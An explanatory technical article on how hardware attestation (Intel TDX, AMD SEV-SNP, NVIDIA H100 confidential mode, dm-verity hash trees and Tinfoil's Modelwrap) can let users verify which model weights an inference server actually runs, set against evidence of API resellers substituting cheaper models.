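# Hardware attestation of the model weights behind AI inference

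## What does it mean for a machine to prove which model it runs?

In hardware attestation, a computer's chips sign a statement about the software they started with, so that someone elsewhere can check it before relying on the machine. In AI inference, where a trained model answers requests, the statement can also cover the model's weights, the numbers that define the model and often take up hundreds of gigabytes. A remote user can then check which model a server holds without taking the word of the server's operator.

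### The user's position

Most software that uses a large language model sends a prompt and the name of a model to an API over the network and receives text back. Nothing in the text shows which weights produced it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) lists what an operator could run instead: a smaller model of the same family, a quantized copy (the same weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory), a fine-tuned variant, or a model of another family. The obvious motive is to save money, though an operator might also reroute requests to relieve an overloaded machine. An operator can also substitute the model for only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for detecting this, calls it "invisible in any single response".

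There is some evidence that resellers serve a different model from the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints at three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which uses an endpoint's answers to crafted questions to estimate which model wrote them. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent on a medical exam benchmark through Google's own API and about 37 percent through the resellers. The fingerprint test is probabilistic, and the team treats a match as evidence, but not proof, of which model an endpoint runs.

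Larger companies face the accusation as well. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, of passing nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude within ten days and showing Kimi's users the answers. Moonshot declined to comment, and Anthropic is its competitor. Providers can also switch models openly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that hand queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to the company's help page, a label in its apps names the model that answered, but this label is still the provider's own statement. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which of the two models they were getting.

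In 2025, users mostly could not determine which model they were using from its text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of quantized models from that of the originals, but accuracy stayed around 50 percent, which is chance level. Asking the model for its name also failed, because a hidden instruction can make it output another model's name.

Statistical audits have improved since. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what share of an endpoint's traffic goes to another model. The estimate was 0.53 when a different model answered everything, and 0.04 when the operator had only adjusted the temperature, a setting for how random the output is. *API-TAIL* scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. In simulated audits of 200 requests, when an endpoint diverted a tenth of its traffic, the method detected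 it with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 test settings. It flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9 percent of the time. But it did poorly when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served by its developer. Under ordinary user settings, it never detected that substitute at a tenth of the traffic, and did so only 7 percent of the time at a quarter. The method can judge only batches of answers, and it accepts some changes in numerical precision as legitimate. It also requires a copy of the advertised weights, which rules out closed models.

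Attestation leaves the text aside and examines the machine.

### The parts of an attestation

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. A quantized copy of a model therefore has a completely different hash from the original, even if no classifier can distinguish their answers. Harmlessly converting the weights to another file format also changes the hash completely.

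A digital signature on a text lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed that exact text. In attestation, the private key sits inside a processor. No one can tell from a public key alone whether it belongs to a genuine processor, so the chip maker issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that it does. Typically the maker's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the individual chip's key. These links form a certificate chain, and a checking program needs only the root key in advance.

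The chip must also protect the running software from the people who administer the server. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip's working space that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or alter. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, who directs the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium, describes a TEE as a set of chip capabilities that typically encrypt data everywhere except on the chip itself. A confidential VM extends this protection to an entire virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. Intel sells the feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP.

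A measurement is a hash of software, settings or data, recorded either by the hardware or by software that has itself already been measured. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of an ordinary computer startup, in which each stage measures the next. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and then starts it, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel before starting that. The kernel could then measure an application. On an inference server, the application loads the weights and can hash them as it does so.

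An attestation report is a list of such measurements, signed with a key that can be traced to the chip maker. Remote attestation means checking the report from a distance before trusting the machine that sent it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also applies the word "attestation" more loosely, to assurances about a model's fairness or performance. A hardware report covers neither, since a model's hash doesn't show whether the model is biased or how well it performs.

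### Who does what

The RATS document, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334, defines a vocabulary of roles that most later work on attestation uses. It prescribes no protocol. The attester is the machine being checked, and it produces the evidence, here the attestation report. The relying party is the person or program that must decide whether to trust the machine. The verifier examines the report for the relying party. An endorser, normally the chip maker, vouches that the attester's hardware measures and signs correctly. Another party supplies reference values, the measurements that a correct machine should show. For an openly published model, that role could be shared by the developer, who posts a hash of the weight files, and whoever builds the server software.

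The report can reach the verifier by two routes. In the background-check model, as Birkholz and colleagues call it, the machine sends its report to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier for a result. In the passport model, the machine sends the report to the verifier itself, receives a signed result and presents that to anyone who asks. A relying party can also run the verifier on its own computer. Using someone else's verifier saves effort, but the relying party must then trust whoever runs it, because it sees the verifier's conclusion instead of the measurements.

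The operator's assurance cannot replace any of this. Bursell imagines asking a host to run a program inside a TEE because he does not trust the host with it. He would learn nothing from the host's report that it had done so, because he would be relying on the word of the party he distrusts.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a developer has published a model whose weights hash to 7c41, and the approved server software hashes to e09b. (Real hashes commonly have 64 or more hexadecimal characters.) A user's program acts as both relying party and verifier, and already holds the chip maker's root key.

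1. The program draws a fresh random number, 58d2, and sends it to the server. Cryptographers call such a number a nonce.
2. The server's chip signs a report that reads: software e09b, weights 7c41, nonce 58d2. The server returns the report with the chip's certificates.
3. The program follows the certificate chain from the chip's key up to the root key, and then uses the chip's public key to check the signature on the report.
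4. It compares the nonce with the one it sent, and the two measurements with the reference values. Everything matches, and the program accepts the machine.

The point of each check is easier to see when an operator tries to get around it.

| What the operator does | Software | Weights | Nonce | Signature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the advertised model | e09b | 7c41 | 58d2 | valid | accept |
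| Loads a quantized copy | e09b | 21fa | 58d2 | valid | reject: wrong weights |
| Resends last week's report | e09b | 7c41 | 9b03 | valid | reject: wrong nonce |
| Loads the copy, then edits the report | e09b | 7c41 | 58d2 | invalid | reject: altered report |
| Rewrites the software to give a false weights hash | b6d8 | 7c41 | 58d2 | valid | reject: wrong software |

In this example, the chip never reads the weight file. It signs the weights hash in the last row, 7c41, which the server software calculated. That hash is trustworthy only because the software hash, e09b, identifies software that hashes the weights correctly and then runs the model from the same weights. A user who checks the weights hash but ignores the software hash therefore can't verify which model is running.

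Even a clean result shows only that, some time after the program drew 58d2, a chip with a certified key signed a list containing 7c41. It doesn't prove that this model is answering the user. The nonce dates the signature but not the measurements, which Birkholz and colleagues point out a machine may have collected long before it signs them. For example, a server could have hashed its weights at startup, weeks ago. The four steps also don't tie the machine that signed to the connection that carries the user's prompts.

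Such a proof is therefore conditional. Cai and colleagues write that attestation shifts the user's trust from the provider's honesty to the integrity of the hardware manufacturer. Some of that trust also shifts to the server software, so the paper calls for open-source components and a way to distribute or verify model hashes.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A TEE can protect integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that the right software and weights run unaltered. Confidentiality means that nobody else reads the prompts, the answers or, where the developer keeps them private, the weights. Proving which model is running is a matter of integrity, but vendors sell most TEE products for confidentiality, as the trade name "confidential computing" suggests.

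Neither prompt secrecy nor use of the advertised weights guarantees the other. A sealed server could keep every prompt secret while answering with a cheaper model, and an operator could run exactly the advertised weights while logging every conversation.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) defines its subject by the secrecy of user data and of the model. It lists the user's ability to verify that the workload is the expected inference system under an "optional" heading. The corresponding check for the owner of the weights is required, because the owner will not release them to an unknown program. In the RATS document's machine-learning example, the relying party is likewise on the model's side: a manufacturer's server sends the model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that has passed attestation. Existing systems can thus often identify software,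 but they use this ability to protect the model from the customer. A user who wants to know which model is running needs to receive the attestation report and have reference values to compare it with.

Adding operators improves integrity but weakens confidentiality, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on the Ethereum research forum by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs. When several operators run the same job, one honest operator can expose a differing result, but every additional operator holding a secret is another place for it to leak. The integrity argument is weaker for language models, because honest servers running the same model can return different outputs, so a differing answer is weak evidence of a substituted model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services with random sampling switched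 off and never got output that exactly matched that of their own local copy of the model.

### Isolation, measurement and custody

The Ritual engineer's essay separates three guarantees that people often treat as one when they speak of "running in a TEE": isolated execution, measurement with attestation, and custody. Custody concerns who physically controls the machine and whether they protect it from tampering.

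Neither isolation nor measurement is enough on its own to prove which weights are running. Isolation alone protects a substitute model as well as the real one, and the user cannot tell which is inside. With measurement alone, the report may be accurate when the chip signs it, but an administrator with access to memory could overwrite the weights afterward. Even when combined, the two depend on the signing key staying inside the chip. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted such keys and forged reports that passed the standard checks.

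Processor makers supply isolation and measurement, but an ordinary report from their chips doesn't show who has custody of the machine. The essay uses Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware that its confidential VMs start with, and anyone can download it and boot it on suitable hardware at home. According to the essay, the resulting Intel TDX report looks exactly like one from a Google data center. The hardware is genuine and the measurements are correct in both cases.

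In the RATS document, Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may want to trust particular machines instead of everything a manufacturer has made. They suggest that an owner could act as endorser and vouch only for devices the owner holds. That works for a company checking its own laptops, but the user of an API holds none of the machines. They are held by the operator or by a cloud company that rents them to the operator, and the operator would save money by loading a cheaper model.

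## What does the hardware's signed report contain?

The CPU and the GPU of a confidential inference server each sign their own attestation report. The worked example above combined the two reports into one list and included a hash of the weights, which neither real report contains by default.

### The CPU report

On Intel processors with TDX, Intel software called the TDX module runs between the confidential VM and the hypervisor, the program a cloud company uses to create and run virtual machines. The module measures each VM as it starts and prevents the host from accessing the VM's memory. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test by the security company CENSUS of TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Google Cloud, lists the report fields that a verifier should check. AMD's SEV-SNP report has most of the same parts.

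| What the field covers | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own security software | MRSEAM, a hash of the TDX module | firmware version numbers |
| The VM's memory at launch | MRTD | launch measurement |
| Software loaded later | runtime measurement registers RTMR0 to RTMR3 | no field |
| Free space for software in the VM | 64 bytes of report data | 64 bytes of report data |
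| Who signs | a quoting enclave outside the VM | a security processor on the chip |

MRTD normally covers only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the VM. Whatever the VM loads afterward has to go into a runtime measurement register. Software can't write a value of its choice there. It submits a hash, and the TDX module combines that with the register's current content:

new value = hash(old value ‖ submitted hash)

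The symbol ‖ means that one string follows the other. The final value depends on every entry and their order, so a program that starts later can't erase the record of an earlier one. A verifier with a log of the entries can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

Software in the VM fills the report data field when it requests a report, typically with a nonce or the hash of a public key, and the hardware signs the content without checking it. A verifier must check the debug setting in the report, because a host can inspect and alter a VM that runs in debug mode.

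The TDX module's report is valid only on the machine that made it. So that a distant verifier can check the contents, the VM passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program in a separate TEE, which signs the contents with an attestation key. Intel calls the result a quote. A key specific to the processor, the PCK, certifies the attestation key, and Intel's certificates connect the PCK to Intel's root key. CENSUS points out that Intel, too, can derive the private half of the PCK. Intel could therefore re-sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain, though CENSUS considers this unlikely.

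AMD's security processor measures the VM and signs the report. It derives its signing key from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of its firmware, so outdated firmware can't sign as if it were the current version. An operator can put hashes of the kernel and other startup files into the VM's initial memory, so that the launch measurement covers them. SEV-SNP has no runtime measurement registers, so recording later events requires an addition such as a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip in which ordinary PCs record their startup. The verifier must then also establish that the virtual TPM is trustworthy.

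Reading these fields is easier than knowing what they should contain. CENSUS packed an Ubuntu kernel, its startup files and its boot settings into one file, calculated the expected measurements, and ran the file on Google Cloud. RTMR1 matched the calculated value. The team didn't calculate RTMR0 in advance, because events during startup make it vary. It could reproduce MRTD with a tool from Google, but Google doesn't publish the firmware's source code, so a match identifies the firmware without showing what it does. The team also rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the published hash. It found no official way to do this for the TDX module, so a verifier had to accept an MRSEAM value supplied by someone else.

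### How an H100 starts and proves its identity

TDX and SEV-SNP protect the CPU and its memory, but a large model runs mostly on the GPU. NVIDIA introduced a full confidential mode with its Hopper-generation H100 GPU. Much of the firmware is closed, and NVIDIA has published little about how the parts work together. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls from the closed ones, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

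Each H100 has its own device identity key, set in fuses on the chip at the factory. An administrator turns on confidential mode by setting a bit in the GPU's permanent memory, and the change takes effect at the next reset. Confidential mode disables performance counters because they could leak information about the work. A developer mode keeps the encryption but turns these counters back on.

After the reset, three small processors inside the GPU matter for attestation:

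- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Code in its read-only memory checks the signature on its firmware, and on some boards an external security chip checks it too.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU. The NVIDIA driver in the confidential VM supplies its firmware as two images. The FSP checks NVIDIA's signature on one of them and starts it, and this code then checks and starts the other.
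- The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up the protected memory and erases it after use. It can also verify and decrypt incoming commands and data. An NVIDIA engineer's forum post, which Gu and colleagues cite, places it after the GSP in the boot order.

This sequence is a secure boot, in which the GPU runs only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature. An old release with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so the GPU performs a measured boot as well. It records hashes of the firmware and of selected settings, which let a verifier tell which signed version is running and whether confidential mode is properly configured. Hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical, partly because nobody could prepare reference values for so many changing states.

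A 2023 NVIDIA talk names the FSP as the processor that produces the attestation report, while the patents name SEC2. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved the function as the design evolved. They argue that the choice of processor doesn't affect security, because users have to trust both anyway.

Next, the driver in the VM and the GSP open a session using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and exchanging keys. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which the two sides compute a shared secret without sending it. Gu and colleagues found that the driver derives 44 keys from this secret. Thirty-two protect the eight engines that copy data in and out, with separate keys for each direction and for user and kernel software. The GSP and SEC2 have six keys each.

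### Checking the GPU's report

A verifier, often a program in the same confidential VM, begins with five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates above them. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

The GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and certain firmware measurements. It signs the certificate for that key with the device identity key. The verifier also uses NVIDIA's online status service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. This check matters because signatures made with a key extracted from a GPU would still be mathematically valid.

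After accepting the chain, the verifier requests the report. Gu and colleagues describe 64 measurement records, each holding the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Another block identifies the driver release and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU. The verifier uses these identifiers to download two reference manifests from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, which NVIDIA releases separately. It checks the manifests' signatures, then compares the measurements in the report with the values the manifests allow, and fails the GPU if any measurement doesn't match.

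The last step is for software in the VM to set the GPU's ready flag. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until this is done. The attestation toolkit can set the flag, but so can a user by hand, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's trusted computing software (NVIDIA, 2025). CENSUS had to set it again after every reboot and found that the attestation report doesn't include it. A working GPU therefore isn't evidence that anyone checked its report. A remote user can rely on the check only if the CPU report identifies startup software that performs it before setting the flag.

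### How the GPU protects its memory

In confidential mode, the H100 reserves most of its memory as a compute protected region, which holds the weights and prompts during inference. A firewall stops the host from reading or writing this region over PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU. The firewall also hides most of the control registers that administrators use to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads returning a nonzero value was 7.94 percent with confidential mode off; with it on, 99.78 percent of reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still gave a nonzero value. Since NVIDIA hasn't documented most of these registers, outsiders can't easily judge whether the ones still visible are harmless.

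The H100 stores the weights unencrypted in the protected region of its memory and relies on access control to keep others out. This memory sits in stacks inside the GPU package. CPUs in confidential mode encrypt their memory, which is typically on separate modules where an attacker can reach the wiring more easily. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the GPU package to probe the connections inside.

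Data must be encrypted on its way to the GPU because it passes through memory that the host can see. The GPU can't read the confidential VM's private memory, and the VM can't write directly into the GPU's protected region, so transfers go through a staging buffer, or "bounce buffer", in ordinary memory. Presumably, software in the VM encrypts each block of weights and places it in the buffer, and a copy engine on the GPU then fetches it, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the cipher, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, which attaches an authentication tag to each message. If the host alters the block, the tag no longer matches. Both sides also keep a message counter, so an old block fails the check if the host sends it again.

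These checks should stop the host from swapping the weights between the VM and the GPU, but outside researchers haven't fully confirmed that. Weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs, and key parts of it are closed. Gu and colleagues rated the security of that path as unknown and called their account of it "reasoned speculation". On the paths they could examine, they found that NVIDIA encrypts the main content but leaves some control data exposed. For example, a malicious host could change the pointers in the command queue between the driver and the GSP to reorder, repeat or drop commands, but it couldn't read or forge them. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA and didn't demonstrate a way to replace a model's weights.

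### The GPU report has no hash of the model

The GPU's measurements cover its firmware and settings but include no hash of the weights or the inference code. Intel's documentation for its verification service (Intel, 2026) shows a sample result for two GPUs. For each GPU, it lists the hardware model, a unique identifier, the nonce, the debug and secure boot status, and the driver and VBIOS versions. The remaining entries record whether the certificates, signatures and measurements passed verification. None of these entries would change if the server in the earlier example loaded the quantized copy, 21fa, instead of the advertised weights, 7c41.

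The "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the kernel driver itself. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel module. The reply explains that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." CENSUS reached the same conclusion and warned that a malicious driver could interfere with the SPDM session, which would undermine the encryption between VM and GPU. The CPU report therefore has to cover the driver, for instance through a measured disk image.

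The following table shows which report would reveal a change on the server.

| Change | CPU report | GPU report |
|---|---|---|
| Different virtual firmware in the VM | changes | same |
| Different Linux kernel | changes, if the startup process measures it | same |
| Modified NVIDIA kernel driver | changes, if measurements cover the VM's disk | same |
| Older VBIOS on the GPU | same | changes |
| GPU in developer mode | same | changes |
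| Quantized copy of the weights | same, unless software adds their hash | same |

The last row is the relevant one for a user who wants to know which model is answering. Measured software has to put a hash of the weights in the CPU report. The GPU report supports this indirectly by showing that the weights went to a genuine GPU in confidential mode, where the host shouldn't be able to alter them.

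### Combining the two reports

A valid TDX quote and a valid GPU report can come from different servers. The quote has no dedicated field for a GPU, and the GPU's measurements don't identify the VM that uses it, so an operator might show a quote from one machine alongside a GPU report from another. Using the same nonce for both shows that both are recent, but it doesn't rule out this substitution, because two machines can receive the same nonce.

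In current single-GPU systems, software in the confidential VM links the CPU and GPU reports. The CPU report identifies the driver and the program that checks the GPU. If these are the approved versions, the user can infer that the driver opened a session with a GPU and that the program checked that GPU's report before allowing any work. Because the user relies on the CPU report as evidence of this check, someone who can forge the CPU report can pair it with a report from a GPU elsewhere.

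CENSUS built such a link by hand, because Intel's combined attestation service didn't work on Google Cloud during its test in April 2025. The exchange went as follows:

1. The client sent a nonce. The server created a key pair and a certificate for encrypted web connections, then requested a TDX quote with the nonce and a hash of the certificate in its report data.
2. The client checked the quote's signature and measurements, the nonce, and the certificate's hash.
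3. The client opened an encrypted connection, made sure that the server used the same certificate, and requested the GPU's attestation.
4. The server drew a second nonce and confirmed that the GPU was ready, in confidential mode and not in developer mode. It then attested the GPU and returned a signed token, which the client validated through NVIDIA's service and compared with its own policy.
5. The client uploaded its workload through the same server.

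The certificate ties the GPU result to the server program that the CPU measured. But the server chose the nonce for the GPU, so the client relied on that program to request a fresh report from the right GPU. A modified program could have returned an old token or one for another GPU, so the client has to check the measurements in step 2 before it accepts anything in step 4.

The test showed that a client can check a CPU and a GPU together on a rented cloud machine, but the setup was fragile at the time. Google still offered these machines only as a preview. The VM crashed with an NVIDIA driver newer than the one the deployment guide specified, and the team couldn't divide the GPU among several users. The team also found a bug in Intel's verification service. CENSUS calls the bug non-malicious, but the bug supports CENSUS's advice to compare the service's result with the original quote.

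Intel's documentation from June 2026 describes a more convenient version for the H100 and the newer B200. A program in the VM collects both kinds of evidence and sends them to Intel. Intel verifies the TDX quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and returns one signed token with both results, covering up to eight GPUs. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, but it still gets reference manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

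A single token saves the client some work, but the separate components must still be reliably bound to one another. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, announced a conference talk that listed this binding among the industry's unsolved problems. They said it should prevent relay attacks, in which a machine passes on another device's answer, and the substitution of one component for another.

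### Blackwell, Rubin and other accelerators

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper, changed the protection around a single GPU more than the content of its report. In August 2025, NVIDIA made confidential mode generally available for a single B200, which still uses staging buffers. It also added support for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which has memory outside the GPU chip and encrypts the traffic to it. Gu and colleagues also found signs in the driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, which the FSP does on Hopper. Intel's sample result from Blackwell GPUs also contains no model hash.

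A larger change is to give the GPU direct access to the VM's memory, which Nertney and Mandakolathur still described as a future option in August 2025. This requires the CPU and GPU to support two standards, TDISP, which governs how a confidential VM admits a device, and IDE, which encrypts the PCIe connection in hardware. Gu and colleagues explain that a trusted component on the CPU side authenticates the GPU, checks its measurements and passes the evidence to the VM, which makes the final decision. The GPU can read the VM's private memory only after the VM accepts it. Direct access removes the staging buffers and moves part of the link between CPU and GPU from the driver to the platform. It still wouldn't identify the model, because the GPU's measurements would cover the same kind of firmware and settings.

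NVIDIA advertises confidential computing for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus between them. This protects weights in transit but doesn't record which weights they are.

Other accelerator makers have offered outside users less to check. By the end of 2025, Google was using its TPUs in Private AI Compute, an attested service for its own consumer products, but it didn't offer cloud customers a TPU with a signed report like the H100's. Amazon Web Services introduced attestation in 2025 for its virtual machines, including those with Trainium chips. Amazon's Nitro virtualization system signs the report, which covers the software the VM starts with. The Trainium chip provides no comparable report. AMD's SEV-SNP processors can host a confidential VM for an NVIDIA GPU, and Gu and colleagues used them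 in their experiments. But AMD released its Instinct MI300X accelerator without an equivalent confidential mode.

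## How do the weights get into a report signed at startup?

The CPU measures a confidential VM while creating it, before the VM has read anything from its disk. The VM then boots its operating system and starts the inference server, which copies the weight files from disk into memory and on to the GPU. The launch measurement therefore doesn't include the weights, as Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in confidential VMs, explains in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*.

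The operator also controls the disk. A TEE protects the VM's memory, but the host supplies every block the VM reads from storage and can change them at any time. A solution has to put a hash of the weights where the chip's signature covers it and make sure that the server loads the bytes that match that hash. Developers can build the weights into the measured system image, have the measured kernel check every disk read, or have a measured server program hash the weights as it loads them.

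### Building the weights into the system image

The most direct method is to treat the model as part of the operating system. But the launch measurement covers only what the host places in the VM's memory at the start, and hundreds of gigabytes of weights don't belong there. An operating system image poses the same problem on a smaller scale, so developers often leave it on disk and measure only its hash.

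*TDX and Guest Images* documents this kind of startup for Cocoon, a network that runs AI models in TDX VMs. The kernel command line, which contains settings passed to the kernel at startup, includes the hash of the system disk. The startup process records the command line and the first startup script in the runtime measurement register RTMR2. The script then reads the hash and opens the disk through a layer that checks the disk's contents.

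The same hash would cover any weights stored on that disk. The verifier would have to trust the firmware, the kernel and the startup script, but it has to trust those anyway. However, every model would need its own system image, and every kernel fix would mean rebuilding and redistributing all of them. Tinfoil decided against this and keeps one VM image for all models, attaching the weights as a separate disk with its own hash.

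### One hash for 140 GB

An ordinary SHA-256 calculation reads a file from beginning to end, so a kernel checking one block in the middle of a 140 GB disk would have to hash the entire disk. A Merkle tree avoids this by dividing the data into fixed-size blocks, hashing each block, and then hashing groups of those hashes, level by level, until a single root hash remains. Changing one bit of the data changes the root hash.

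Textbook Merkle trees combine hashes in pairs. The Linux component that Cocoon and Tinfoil use, dm-verity, combines many more at once. In Tinfoil's format, every block has 4,096 bytes and every SHA-256 hash has 32, so 128 hashes fit into one block. For 140 GB of weights, the tree looks like this:

| Level | Number of blocks | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 34,179,688 | 140,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 4,096 |
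| Hashes of the data blocks | 267,029 | 34,179,688 ÷ 128 |
| Next level | 2,087 | 267,029 ÷ 128 |
| Next level | 17 | 2,087 ÷ 128 |
| Top block | 1 | 17 ÷ 128 |

Each result is rounded up, and the hash of the top block is the root hash. The four hash levels total 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 GB, which is 0.79 percent of 140 GB. Nearly all of that is in the lowest level, which stores a 32-byte hash for each 4,096-byte data block, or 1/128 of the block's size. The overhead is therefore about 0.8 percent for a model of any realistic size, and Tinfoil measured the same figure.

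To check a data block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the entry in the level above. It then hashes the block that contains this entry, compares that result with the next level, and continues up to the root. This takes five hash calculations. A tree built from pairs would have 26 levels above the data instead of four. The kernel can also keep verified hash blocks in memory, so reading a whole disk doesn't require rechecking the upper levels for every data block.

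The tree can be stored on the untrusted disk next to the data. An operator who replaced a data block would also have to replace every hash above it, up to the root. But the root is part of the measured settings, so changing it would change the attestation report.

### Checking every read with dm-verity

When the server program reads part of a weight file, dm-verity fetches the blocks from disk and checks them against the root hash. If a block doesn't match, the program gets a read error instead of the data. The program needs no changes, so Tinfoil can run the standard version of vLLM, a widely used inference server. Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to detect changes to their system software.

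The report may be signed before the VM has read any of the weights. It identifies the kernel and a root hash, and the kernel refuses any data from the weights disk that doesn't match that hash. A verifier has to trust the kernel and the startup code that activates dm-verity, and also needs to know that the server program reads its weights only from the protected disk.

### From a Hugging Face commit to a running model

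Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap applies dm-verity to models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing weights. The blog article describes putting the root hash on the kernel command line. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a slightly longer chain, with a configuration file in between:

1. Someone gives Modelwrap the name of a Hugging Face repository and a commit, which identifies one exact version of its files. Modelwrap downloads the files, compares them with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a standard directory layout.
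2. Modelwrap packs the files into a disk image with EROFS, a read-only Linux filesystem.
3. A standard Linux tool, veritysetup, builds the hash tree and outputs the root hash.
4. The root hash goes into a file called `tinfoil-config.yml`, which also specifies the VM image, the server program and the command that starts it.
5. The SHA-256 hash of this file goes on the kernel command line, which the CPU's report covers.
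6. When the VM starts, measured code hashes the configuration file on disk and compares the result with the command line. It then opens the weight disk through dm-verity, using the root hash from the file.
7. vLLM starts and loads the weights, while dm-verity checks every block.

A verifier can see from the configuration file what the server does with the disk. Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives an example for Google's Gemma 4 31B. The entry contains the commit, a root hash that begins with 0900ca6b, and the size of the data, 62,578,683,904 bytes. The start command directs vLLM to a folder with the same root hash in its name. The `served-model-name` setting determines only the name that users see in the API, so a verifier should ignore it and check that the folder name contains the root hash from the entry.

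Modelwrap takes none of its security settings from the weight disk, because the host could have altered them. According to Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), the hash algorithm and block sizes are constants in the software, and the size of the data comes from the attested configuration. The salt, an extra value that goes into every hash in the tree, also comes from that configuration. Modelwrap calculates it from the repository's name and the commit. Identical weights from two repositories therefore have different root hashes, so a verifier can't confirm that the weights match by comparing those hashes directly.

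Tinfoil timed the preparation of three models.

| Model | Size | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

For the two large models, that is about 0.7 GB per second, and Tinfoil has to do it only once per version. But dm-verity also slows loading when a server starts. On a fast solid-state drive, loading weights that weren't already in memory took about 80 percent longer with dm-verity than without it. Tinfoil expects Linux 6.19 to reduce this slowdown, since it speeds up such reads by roughly 35 percent. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer affects speed, but it also can't detect later changes to the loaded model.

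Besides the kernel command line, a hash can go in a field that the host fills when it launches the VM. AMD calls this field HOST_DATA, and Intel calls it MR_CONFIG_ID. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how Confidential Containers, an open-source project, uses it. The host enters the hash of a policy file that lists the permitted software. Measured code in the VM checks the file against the field and starts only what the policy permits. If the host enters a different hash, that hash appears in the signed report, and the verifier can reject the report. A policy file could also include the root hash of a weight disk.

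### A server that hashes its own weights

A measured program can hash whatever weights it loads and add the hash to a report, so the weights don't have to be fixed in advance. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype that does this on a server with Intel TDX and an H100. Their program computes one SHA-256 hash over all the weights when the server starts and reuses it for every request.

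Hashing the weights took 58.4 seconds for Ministral-8B, 59.1 seconds for OLMo-2-7B and 65.1 seconds for Gemma 2 9B. If Ministral's weights take up two bytes per parameter, or about 16 GB, the program hashed less than 0.3 GB per second. At that rate, 140 GB would take between eight and nine minutes. The measurement code is in Python, and a faster version seems possible, but a single SHA-256 calculation can't be divided among processor cores because each step needs the result of the one before. A hash tree can be divided this way because its data blocks are hashed independently.

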